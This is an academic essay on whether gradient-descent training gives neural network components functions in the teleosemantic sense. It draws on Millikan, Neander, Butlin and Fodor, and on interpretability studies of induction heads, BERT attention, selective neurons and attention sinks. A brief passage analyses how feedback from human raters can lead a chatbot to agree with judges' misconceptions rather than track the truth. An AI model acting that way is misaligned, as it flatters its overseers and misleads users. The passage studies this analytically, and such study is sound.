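Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, while gradient descent computes a direction that should reduce error before changing the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but they don't think it matters. In defending the view that language models represent the world, they appeal to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. They argue that training is a form of artificial selection because it tends to retain the weight configurations that reduce prediction error. In their view, natural selection and training both provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

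Millikan, Neander and Garson define a part's function by the reason it was copied or retained, and their definitions don't require the part to have arisen at random. If mutations for thick fur were more common in cold places, keeping warm could still be the fur's function. So directed change alone doesn't rule out functions under any of these accounts.

Gradient descent is a problem for the strong theory, which requires selection to have favoured a part over some alternative. It computes one direction and moves the weights that way, without building the networks that other directions would have produced. The old weights were a real alternative to the new ones, but the basic procedure replaces them without checking which version performs better.

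A programmer could instead train a network by making a hundred copies, changing each at random, keeping the one with the lowest loss, and repeating the process. This would be selection among actual variants. If the surviving networks happened to match the stages of a gradient descent run exactly, then on the strong theory the heads in the selected network could have functions that the heads in the gradient-descent network lack, even though both sets had the same weights and effects at every stage. A defender of the strong theory could accept this, but would have to explain why the discarded copies make such a difference.

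### No offspring and only one lineage

Nothing reproduces during a training run. Gradient descent overwrites each weight with a slightly different value. Training therefore doesn't satisfy Neander's definition or Buller's weak theory as he stated it, since both require ancestors that reproduced.

Millikan's definition applies in part. Her first condition requires copying, and we could meet it only by treating each updated head as a copy of the head one step earlier. That seems a stretch, since we don't think of a person's heart as a copy of the heart they had yesterday. But her second condition doesn't require copying, so components can still have derived proper functions. Retention is enough for Garson, and Dretske and Shea allow that learning can confer functions without reproduction.

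A training run has only a single network that changes over time. Dretske and Shea can accept this, because neither requires a population when functions come from learning. Garson, however, requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting.

The population under selection could be whole networks. Developers can train several versions of a model and discard the worse ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that language models undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, through the many choices involved in designing them. But the network that developers keep usually differs in many ways from the one they discard, so their choice is rarely evidence that they kept a particular head for its effect.

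### Populations inside a network

For gradient descent to fit Garson's account more closely, parts of one network would need to compete. They can do so, for example, in a network with two routes from input to output, each passing through two weights. A route's strength is the product of its weights. The network should output 1 when the input is 1, so training stops once the two strengths add up to 1.

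The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight on its route, so the stronger route grows faster. Suppose the routes start with strengths of 0.01 and 0.001, and the two weights within each route are equal. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps the strengths in a ratio of ten to one, and they end at about 0.91 and 0.09. The weaker route would have grown to 1 on its own, but the stronger route limited its growth by removing the error that drove both.

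Hard rocks on a beach don't affect soft ones in this way, so the routes come closer than the rocks do to satisfying Garson's requirement. But both routes survive, whereas the losing synapses on a muscle fibre disappear.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, propose a much larger population, the random starting weights. They regard these weights as a pool of variation in which gradient descent amplifies useful patterns and diminishes others. They add that the process isn't iterative, because training has no way to generate new variation on top of what it has already built.

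A single round of selection could be enough to give a component a function, as it is when synapses compete for a muscle fibre. The weakness of treating gradient descent as such a round is that it also changes the patterns it amplifies, so a useful pattern in the trained network may not have been in the original pool.

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019, may seem to supply the missing candidates for selection. According to the hypothesis, a large network contains sparse subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the whole network's performance when trained in isolation. Perhaps ordinary training selects one of these winning tickets from an enormous number of losing ones.

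Subnetworks overlap too much to form a population in the usual sense. A network with ten weights has 1,024 possible subsets of weights, and each weight belongs to 512 of them. Changing one weight therefore changes half of the population. A subnetwork's success in isolation also doesn't show that training the full network favoured it over other subnetworks.

Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, avoid the overlap by treating separate groups of weights as populations. In their experiment, each group belonged to one neuron. They gave each neuron an additional number, its population mass, which started at 1 and multiplied the neuron's weights. Gradient descent changed the weights as usual, while the masses followed a rule from evolutionary game theory:

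growth of a neuron's mass = mass × (its fitness − average fitness)

A neuron's fitness was the sensitivity of the loss to the neuron's mass, minus a small penalty for large mass. Shah and Khan trained a network with 768 of these neurons on handwritten digits, and it classified 98.1 per cent of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to about 95.5 per cent when they removed the 35 per cent of neurons with the lowest masses, and to about 88 per cent when they removed half of the neurons.

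This network underwent selection partly because Shah and Khan built a selection rule into it, so we can learn little from the result about ordinary gradient descent. No neuron's mass fell below 0.6, so none went extinct, and the researchers had to remove the low-ranking ones themselves. They reported only one run for each version of the rule.

Their measure of fitness is also a poor match for selected-effect functions. It ignores whether a larger mass would raise or lower the loss, so a harmful neuron can be as fit as a helpful one. A neuron might have persisted under this rule because it was influential, even if it was not useful.

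### Learning without a population

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can confer functions even though it acts on a single system. Natural selection makes traits more or less common in a population, while learning preserves or modifies the features of one system. In both cases, a feature's effects lead to feedback that helps determine whether the feature lasts. Butlin holds that a feature that becomes stable in this way has the function of producing the effect that made it stable.

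Butlin follows Shea in adding learning from feedback to natural selection as a second source of functions. This is safer than saying that anything that persists because of its effects has a function, which would imply that the leak in Boorse's hose has one. Butlin also points out that learning procedures themselves have functions, since either evolution or a designer produced them.

He mainly asks what makes a trained system an agent. He begins with Dretske's conditions for action, which require the system to have learned to produce the behaviour in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment.

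Butlin applies Dretske's conditions to AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activation in AlexNet might correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern leads to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak for agency.

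AlexNet had to acquire its panda pattern in training, unlike Dretske's rat, which did not have to acquire its internal state through learning. Lan and colleagues found that learning in different layers of their networks often peaked at the same training steps, which would fit with detectors and the connections that use them developing together. Even so, once a pattern has begun to indicate pandas, training can strengthen its connection to the label because it indicates them.

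To distinguish agents from systems like AlexNet, Butlin compares two kinds of training. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the system's output has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a numerical reward for the system's action, and that action helps determine the situation the system faces next.

His example of reinforcement learning is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. It estimates the value Q of each action, meaning the total reward it can expect to follow, and corrects the estimate using an error:

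error = R + γ × Q of the best next action − Q of the action just taken

R is the immediate reward, and γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose an action earns no points but leads to a position where the best next action has an estimated value of 10. If the first action's estimate is 2 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. DQN then raises its estimate of the first action, so it can eventually choose that action because of the position it leads to.

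Butlin concludes that supervised and reinforcement learning can both give features functions, but only reinforcement learning gives whole systems goals. A network trained by supervised learning to imitate every move of a reinforcement learner would still not be an agent, because its own training was insensitive to the later benefits of those moves. So even if training has given an attention head the function of copying text, the model may not have a goal.

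Reinforcement learning also fits the selected-effect accounts better than supervised learning does in one respect. The system produces an output, and training responds to how well that output did. Supervised learning compares the output with a correct answer, regardless of what the output would have led to.

### When fine-tuning follows pre-training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, since the text determines the correct answer and the model's predictions don't affect what text it is given next. Developers then fine-tune the model to make it more useful, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers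 train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models clearly undergo something like learning. They find it less clear that models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but they think learning may be enough to give models functions. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. When raters reward truthful answers, fine-tuning can add the "ultimate" function of producing factually correct statements. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model temporary functions. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so it cannot explain why an attention head is in the network.

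*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, expresses doubt that current language models meet the selection-history condition in the way teleosemantics requires. It concludes that features in pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that a language model's history of selection depends on human raters for its connection to the world. Both objections concern whether training selects for tracking text, beliefs or the world, and leave open whether an attention head could have a simpler function such as copying.

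The last stage of training doesn't automatically determine a component's function. Suppose an induction head forms in pre-training because copying helps the model predict repeated phrases. The developers then fine-tune the model to answer questions about documents, and raters prefer answers with accurate quotations. If weakening the head would lead to worse quotations and lower ratings, fine-tuning helps to maintain it. On a modern-history account, which considers only recent selection, copying is still the head's function, although the benefit that maintains the head is now accurate quotation rather than better prediction of repeated phrases.

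Suppose another head helps the model predict code in a rare programming language, and no such code appears in fine-tuning. If the head has no effect on the fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning gives no reason to keep or change it. Any selected-effect function it has must come from pre-training. On a modern-history account, whether the head keeps that function depends on whether pre-training counts as recent or, in Schwartz's version, on whether the head is still useful. If fine-tuning includes weight decay, the head will also slowly weaken, and it may survive only because the developers stopped training before it had faded.

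## Which of several correlated effects a component was selected for

Even if training counts as selection, we still need to know which of a component's effects it selected for. In the training data, a component's useful effects often occur together with effects that make no difference, and sometimes several useful effects occur together.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a thing from selection *for* one of its properties. Suppose we shake a box of balls over a sieve, and all the small balls happen to be green. Only green balls fall through, so there is selection of green balls. But there is selection only for smallness, because size determined which balls fell. If we had painted the small balls red beforehand, the same balls would have fallen through.

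In the same way, there was selection of hearts that thump, but selection only for pumping. Selected-effect theorists use "selection for" in this causal sense, so one effect can be the function while another that always accompanies it is not.

### What the frog's detector is for

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that it sees. Where frogs evolved, such things were often flies, which are food. Selection might have favoured the frog's detector for finding flies, for finding food, or for finding small, dark, moving things. Snapping at a drifting speck of dirt is a mistake if the detector was selected for finding food, but not if it was selected for finding small, dark, moving things.

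The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot determine which of several correlated effects the detector was selected for. Suppose the flies in the frog's habitat were the only small dark moving things there. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have been equally useful. We could describe the detector's function either way, and what its signal represents would depend on which description we chose.

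According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard reply is Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for. The distinction works for the heart but not for the frog, because both of the fly's properties made a difference. The frog noticed the fly because it was small, dark and moving, and benefited because the fly was nutritious.

In 1995 Neander illustrated this problem with a gene in an antelope. The gene changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene because of every step in this chain, and the history of selection does not single out one step as the function.

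An induction head has a similar chain of effects. It copies a token, which raises the logit of the correct next token, which lowers the loss. If training favoured the head, it did so for all three effects, so copying and improving prediction are not rival candidates for the head's function. A head that wrongly promotes "sat" has copied a token without improving the prediction.

Millikan and Neander both think we can still say what the frog's signal represents, but they disagree about what that is. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, which is the frog's system for catching prey. That system helped earlier frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so in her view the signal represents frog food. Neander looks at what the detector responds to. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to them. She thinks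 the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make mistakes on Neander's view, for example if brain damage causes it to snap at an experimenter's hand.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to test Millikan's answer. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state triggered by red. The mutants enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account the brain state represents the absence of snorf, while on Neander's it represents red.

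Pietroski thought Millikan's answer was implausible, because a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepted this consequence and replied that a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it, since otherwise no animal's perception could represent food as nutritious.

Neander faces a different problem. The frog's visual system responds both to the light that reaches the retina and to the object that reflected it, so she needs to explain why the signal represents the object rather than the light. She answers that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

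### Two cues for one target

Gradient descent can favour two cues at once even when either would be enough. Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two weights:

output = w₁a + w₂b

We train it to output *a*, and in every training example *b* happens to be exactly 2*a*. Both weights start at zero. The loss is the squared error:

L = e², where e = a − (w₁a + w₂b)

The slopes are

- slope for w₁ = −2ea
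- slope for w₂ = −2eb = −4ea

The second slope is always twice the first, so each update moves w₂ twice as far as w₁. Since both started at zero, w₂ = 2w₁ throughout training. With small enough steps, the weights settle where the error is zero:

w₁a + w₂(2a) = a, so w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

Substituting 2w₁ for w₂ gives 5w₁ = 1. The final weights are w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4.

On the training data, the first input contributes 0.2*a* to the output and the second contributes 0.4 × 2*a* = 0.8*a*. So *b* supplies 80 per cent of the output, although the network could have done the task perfectly with weights of 1 and 0. Now suppose that the network receives an input where *a* = 1 and *b* = −2:

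output = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.6

A network that used *a* alone would output 1. The two networks produce identical outputs on every training example, but on this input one of them gets even the sign wrong. Image classifiers can fail in a similar way when they rely on faint patterns that happened to correlate with the right label.

Training favoured both cues, since each weight grew because its growth reduced the error. A weight's share of the fall in loss is proportional to the square of its slope, so the weight on *b* also accounts for 80 per cent of the improvement. Sober's distinction therefore doesn't show that training selected for the use of *a* and merely carried *b* along.

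The larger share for *b* doesn't mean that *b* was the better guide, since each cue predicted the target perfectly. It comes entirely from the scale of the numbers. If *b* = k*a* throughout training, then

share of the output supplied by b = k² ÷ (1 + k²)

The share is 50 per cent if *b* equals *a*, and 20 per cent if *b* is half of *a*. Recording the same measurement in different units would therefore change how much the network relies on it.

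The starting weights matter too. A network that begins with weights of 1 and 0 makes no errors, so gradient descent never changes it. Adding a little weight decay would slowly move its weights close to 0.2 and 0.4 as well, because the squares of those weights add up to 0.2 instead of 1.

A property that the network cannot detect is more like the colour of the balls. Suppose we recorded all the large values of *a* on Mondays, but the day isn't one of the inputs. Large outputs would then be correlated with Mondays, but neither weight would have grown because of the day.

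On Neander's approach, the function of the weight on *b* is to respond to *b*, which the weight also did on the new input. Millikan's approach starts from the use of the output, which is to match *a*. The weight on *b* helped with this only because *b* was always twice *a*. That relation is therefore a Normal condition for the weight's success, and the new input violates it.

### Words, facts and beliefs

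In the text used to train language models, what people write, what they believe and what is true tend to go together. After "The capital of Poland is", the word "Warsaw" is the most likely continuation, what people believe, and the correct answer. If training favoured an internal state that leads to this answer, it could have done so because the state tracks what people write, what they believe or what is true.

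Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spreads for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict likely text. Since most people would still believe that the capital was Warsaw, this case doesn't distinguish predicting likely text from reporting what most people believe. A familiar saying might, because the most likely continuation of "The moon is made of" could be "green cheese", which almost nobody believes.

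Williams follows Shea in deciding which task a model performs by asking which outcomes training stabilised. In pre-training, predicting a true statement lowers the loss only if the statement is what the text contains. So Williams argues that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce statistically probable continuations, even though these are often accurate.

The same reasoning applies when researchers find a resemblance between a model's activations and the world. Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that the activations produced by colour words in several language models modestly mirror the similarities between the colours. Williams points out that this could be a side effect, because the way people use colour words also mirrors those similarities and the models may be relying only on patterns in the words. If so, there was, in Sober's terms, selection of states that resemble the colours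 but not selection for the resemblance.

Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that language models can acquire functions that concern the world. They have developed two separate arguments for this since their 2023 preprint, and published the final version in February 2026.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training starts from the claim that a model needs fewer parameters to track a situation than to memorise the vast number of ways people can describe it. As evidence, they cite Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encode whether a square is empty, holds one of the current player's pieces or holds one of the opponent's. When they shifted the activations along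 such a direction, so that an opponent's piece was encoded as the current player's, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

This experiment shows that the model uses the encoded position, and training plausibly favoured the encoding because it helped predict legal moves. But the listed moves completely determine the position, so the position is a fact about the written record as much as about a board. The two descriptions fit every training example equally well, which raises Fodor's problem again. The result is good evidence that pre-training can favour more than simple counts of which moves appear together, but weaker evidence that it favours tracking something beyond the text. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this argument more tentative than their other one and say they find it most plausible for games and other domains with strict rules.

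Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider fine-tuning in which judges always prefer the more truthful of two answers. They argue that this process favours internal states because they carry information about the world, which makes the answers truthful. A model can make many factual errors and still have states whose function is to track the facts, much as a frog can have states whose function is to track flies and still often miss them.

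Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether a model has meaningful states, when pre-training produces most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the source of a model's abilities is a separate question from what its states are about. They imagine two models with identical weights, one fine-tuned in the normal way and one that reached those weights by luck through pre-training alone. In their view, states that fine-tuning connected to the world in the first model would lack that connection in the second. No experiment on the finished networks could reveal this difference.

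*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees about both stages. It links pre-trained states to word statistics, and fine-tuned states to human beliefs as expressed in text and in ratings of outputs. It also denies that a model needs states directed at the world to understand things that matter in the world. Like the argument from fine-tuning, its argument depends on what the training history must contain for a state to represent something, and does not trace how particular components developed.

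*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary system, SmartCredit, that helps explain why someone might say a component was selected for tracking people's beliefs rather than the facts. SmartCredit gives loan applicants a score between 1 and 1,000. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores. Suppose the assessors consistently underrated people who moved house often. A network that copied this mistake would have a lower loss than one that judged those people correctly. Similarly, if the judges of a chatbot's answers share a misconception, they will prefer the false answer, and training will strengthen whatever produced it.

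*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that language models have access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort them. But this doesn't rule out functions that concern the world. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities from others, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, and a frog detects flies only through light. By Neander's reasoning, a model could respond to facts by responding to human judgments.

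The feedback still differs, because a frog that swallows something fly-like is nourished only if it is food, whereas a chatbot that convinces a judge gets the same reward whether or not its answer is true. Truth affects training only where judges can recognise errors, for example by looking up the answer. So fine-tuning might favour tracking the facts about capital cities but favour agreeing with the judges on questions they cannot check.

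Coelho Mollo and Millière consider some recent robot-control models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting because their training connects perception, action and success. How much this helps again depends on the feedback. If training rewards a robot for picking up a cup, the reward depends directly on where the cup is. If the robot only learns to imitate recorded movements, the loss measures how closely it matches those movements.

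A model's states might also track things that don't correspond to any human concept. The network with two weights is a simple example, since its output follows 0.2*a* + 0.4*b*, which is neither of the cues we named. A state in a language model could likewise track a mixture of common wording, accepted opinion and fact, in proportions that depend partly on the scale each happens to have.

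## Testing selected-effect claims against training history

A claim that training favoured a component for one of its effects is about the past, so the best evidence comes from the training run. Some research teams save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate steps. Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to find out when a structure arose and whether it had the effect at that time.

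Researchers have to intervene during training to find out why a structure persisted, because checkpoints don't show this. They can prevent the structure from forming and see what the network does worse, which shows whether the structure was useful. Or they can leave the structure free to form but take away the benefit it is supposed to provide, for example by giving the network another way to get it. If the structure then fails to appear, the benefit probably maintained it. Taking away the benefit tests a selected-effect claim more directly, but blocking the structure is often easier.

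### Saphra's case against studying only finished networks

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra criticised explaining a network's parts without looking at how they developed. She opened with the old European belief that a nesting bird was honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick. Only the evolutionary history of the cuckoo's behaviour shows that the bird is its victim. Saphra argued that interpretability researchers similarly tell appealing stories about attention patterns and selective neurons, and that examining earlier checkpoints might show these stories to be wrong.

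She borrowed several categories from evolutionary biology:

- A vestigial component was useful earlier in training and is no longer used, like the human tailbone.
- A dependent component can develop only after something else has, as complex eyes developed only after simple light sensing.
- Competing components hold each other back, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes.
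- A side effect, or by-product, is something that training produced without favouring it. Saphra compared such parts to junk DNA.

On a selected-effect account, a by-product has no function. A vestigial component once had a function, but has lost it if only recent selection counts. Dependence and competition are relations between components, and one component can have both.

Saphra accepted that some claims need no history, such as that a neuron is active when the input has a certain property. She also accepted that watching a network train is not enough to establish causes. In a later blog post, *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, she distinguished between observing a structure, correlating it with an ability across many networks, and intervening on it. Researchers can do each of these on finished networks or during training.

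The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings that differ from one female to the next. Charles Swynnerton proposed that the markings help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Early naturalists had taken them for camouflage. When a species that suffers from such parasites spreads to islands without them, its eggs lose their intricate markings over later generations. This is strong evidence for Swynnerton's explanation because the markings fade once their supposed benefit is gone.

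In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) extend Saphra's argument to AI research in general. They want a theory of training that lets researchers predict a model's properties from its training set-up, intervene when a run is going wrong and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They complain that most interpretability research describes a model's computations without asking why they developed, and that it often examines a single checkpoint of a single model. They cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the overall mechanisms stayed the same but the particular components involved changed considerably. So a neuron's history may differ from the history of the job it now does.

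### Suppressing syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attention pattern in BERT is useful or only a side effect. BERT is an older language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Some of its heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, for example from a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads from a trained model did more damage than removing others. But across 25 separately trained models, the amount of this attention correlated with neither the loss nor grammatical ability.

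Chen and colleagues first trained BERT three times from different random starting weights. After about 20,000 steps, syntactic attention rose abruptly and the loss began to fall steeply. Soon afterwards, the models improved on a test of whether they assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one.

The order of events suggested that grammatical ability depended on syntactic attention, so the researchers changed the training objective to find out:

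new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbours

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results below are averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. The loss shown excludes the added term.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | Score on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
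| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The models that Chen and colleagues penalised for the pattern throughout training never showed the sudden rise in grammatical ability. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, where other parts might have formed around a pattern that was no longer needed. But the penalised models still scored above the 0.5 that guessing would give, so they learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Rewarding the pattern didn't improve the grammar score, and it made the loss much worse.

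The brief penalty gave slightly better models than ordinary training, but the advantage was no longer significant after further training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another strategy, because the penalised models' loss fell sharply much earlier, at about 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty during that fall produced the worst models of all, and syntactic attention never made its usual jump if the penalty stayed on longer.

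The experiment shows that syntactic attention helps BERT learn, so the pattern is probably not a by-product. It is weaker evidence that training favoured the pattern for its effect on grammar, because grammatical neighbours also tend to be informative about each other's meaning, and the penalty discouraged every use of that information. One possible test is to train BERT on text with scrambled word order, which would remove the grammatical benefit, and check whether the same heads still form.

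### Clamping the parts of an induction head

Induction heads often form abruptly, after a long period in which the loss hardly changes. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. The network received two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third that belonged with one of them. Labels changed at random between examples, so the network could not memorise them. At first it learned only to choose between the two labels, with 50 per cent accuracy. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent.

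Singh and colleagues used a method they called clamping. They made one part of the computation work perfectly from the start of training and let gradient descent learn the rest. To see why this is informative, suppose the output is the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

slope for a = −(1 − abc) × bc

If all three start at 0.01, the slope for *a* is about −0.0001, so *a* barely moves. If we clamp *b* and *c* at 1, the slope for *a* is about −1, nearly 10,000 times as steep. Three parts that are useful only together therefore change very slowly at first, then quickly once each begins to make the others useful.

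The researchers also found three such parts in the transformer: the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head's matching step, and its copying of the label. When they clamped everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly with no initial plateau. When they clamped only the first-layer computation, the loss still dropped abruptly, but this took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. Using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching only, while using more labels slowed the learning of copying only.

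A previous-token head's output lowers the loss only if a later head uses it, and each part of the circuit developed faster when the researchers supplied the others. So training strengthened the parts because of what they did together. But this evidence is about how the parts formed in a small network trained on an artificial task, so it doesn't show why induction heads persist in a large language model.

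Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, although one would have been enough. When the researchers disabled all but one of these heads throughout training, whichever head remained still learned the task, though somewhat later. The head that learned fastest on its own also became the strongest when all eight trained together. This looks like the competition Garson requires, but the second-strongest head in the full network was one of the slower ones on its own, so the strongest head may have helped it as well as competed with it.

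*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a related intervention, in which researchers chose the first 1.2 billion training tokens to help a circuit form, then trained normally up to 100 billion tokens. The circuit formed sooner, and the model still had an advantage at the end. The highest-ranking heads changed while the circuit was forming, which supports the warning against confusing the history of a job with the history of one component.

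### Neurons that matter only at the start

Image classifiers contain many neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture, such as pandas. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this preference as follows:

selectivity = (response to favourite class − response to other classes) ÷ (sum of the two)

Ranadive and colleagues studied selective neurons in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes. A neuron with an average response of 0.8 to pandas and 0.2 to everything else has a selectivity score of 0.6. In all but the last group of layers, ablating the most selective neurons of the trained network did less damage than ablating neurons at random. The researchers wanted to know why training had produced selective neurons that seemed so unimportant.

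They found that selectivity rises sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures), then drops over the next few, though never to zero. Ablating the selective neurons also did more damage at this early stage than later. They then trained networks with a strong penalty on selectivity. When the penalty applied from the start, the networks were significantly less accurate throughout training. When it began after five epochs, they did almost as well as unpenalised networks, and even starting it after one epoch did little harm.

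Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the remaining selectivity is a vestige of early training, and Biderman and colleagues accept this explanation. If they are right, experiments on the finished network would not have shown what selectivity was good for.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones even in the early epochs, so support comes mainly from the penalty experiments. A weak penalty made little difference, and a strong one might disrupt the first epoch for reasons unrelated to selectivity. The networks recovered, though slowly, when the researchers switched the penalty off after a few epochs, so early selectivity is not strictly necessary. In the last group of layers, selective neurons remained important throughout training.

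Even if the selectivity is vestigial, the neurons may not be. A neuron that has lost most of its preference for pandas can still help classify pictures. On a modern-history account, that neuron would still have a function, though a different one than before.

### Heads that change roles

Some attention heads seem to go through a change of this kind. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compare induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. Function-vector heads represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Some heads score highly as both types, so they also ablated induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as ablating random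 heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads did much more harm.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, except in the smaller models. Researchers had used "in-context learning" to refer to two different capacities, and each type of head contributes more to one of them.

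Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. A head with this history would resemble an insect wing that first warmed the body and later enabled flight.

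They also considered that such a head might do both jobs, and that its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. They thought this fitted their ablation results less well. They suggested removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads need them as precursors.

An effect can change from harmful to helpful during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Partway through training, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the repeated name, "John", with an average logit difference of −0.753. By the end, it preferred the correct name, "Mary", by 3.790. Disrupting the model's activations at the second mention of "John" by patching them made the earlier checkpoint prefer the correct name, but made the finished model perform worse.

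So if training favoured the information the earlier model stored at that position, the reason was not that it helped choose "Mary". The information might have helped on ordinary text, where names often recur. The patch replaced everything stored at that position, so the experiment can't identify which head or feature was responsible.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little information. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that about 80 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, form strong sinks.

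Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks limit how much information mixes across positions. After many layers of mixing, the vectors at different positions may become too similar to be useful. The first token usually has a small value vector, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. One head in Google's Gemma 7B, for example, attends to the first token, and so has little effect, unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

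To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much more when they removed the special marker that normally comes first. But Gemma was trained with the marker, so removing it may have disrupted the model in other ways. They also found stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, as their argument predicts. They infer that sinks must be important because they are widespread and nobody designed them. That doesn't follow, because a by-product can also be widespread and undesigned, like the thumping sound that every heart makes.

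The rival view is that sinks are a by-product of softmax, the formula that converts a head's scores into proportions adding up to one. Because of this constraint, even a head with nothing to contribute must assign its attention to some token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) fits this view and describes the first token's keys as acting like a fixed bias that attracts attention.

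Experiments with gated attention help decide between these views. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. When these numbers are near 0, a head can contribute little without needing a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the gated models predicted text slightly better. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that sinks develop during training much less in gated models than in ungated ones.

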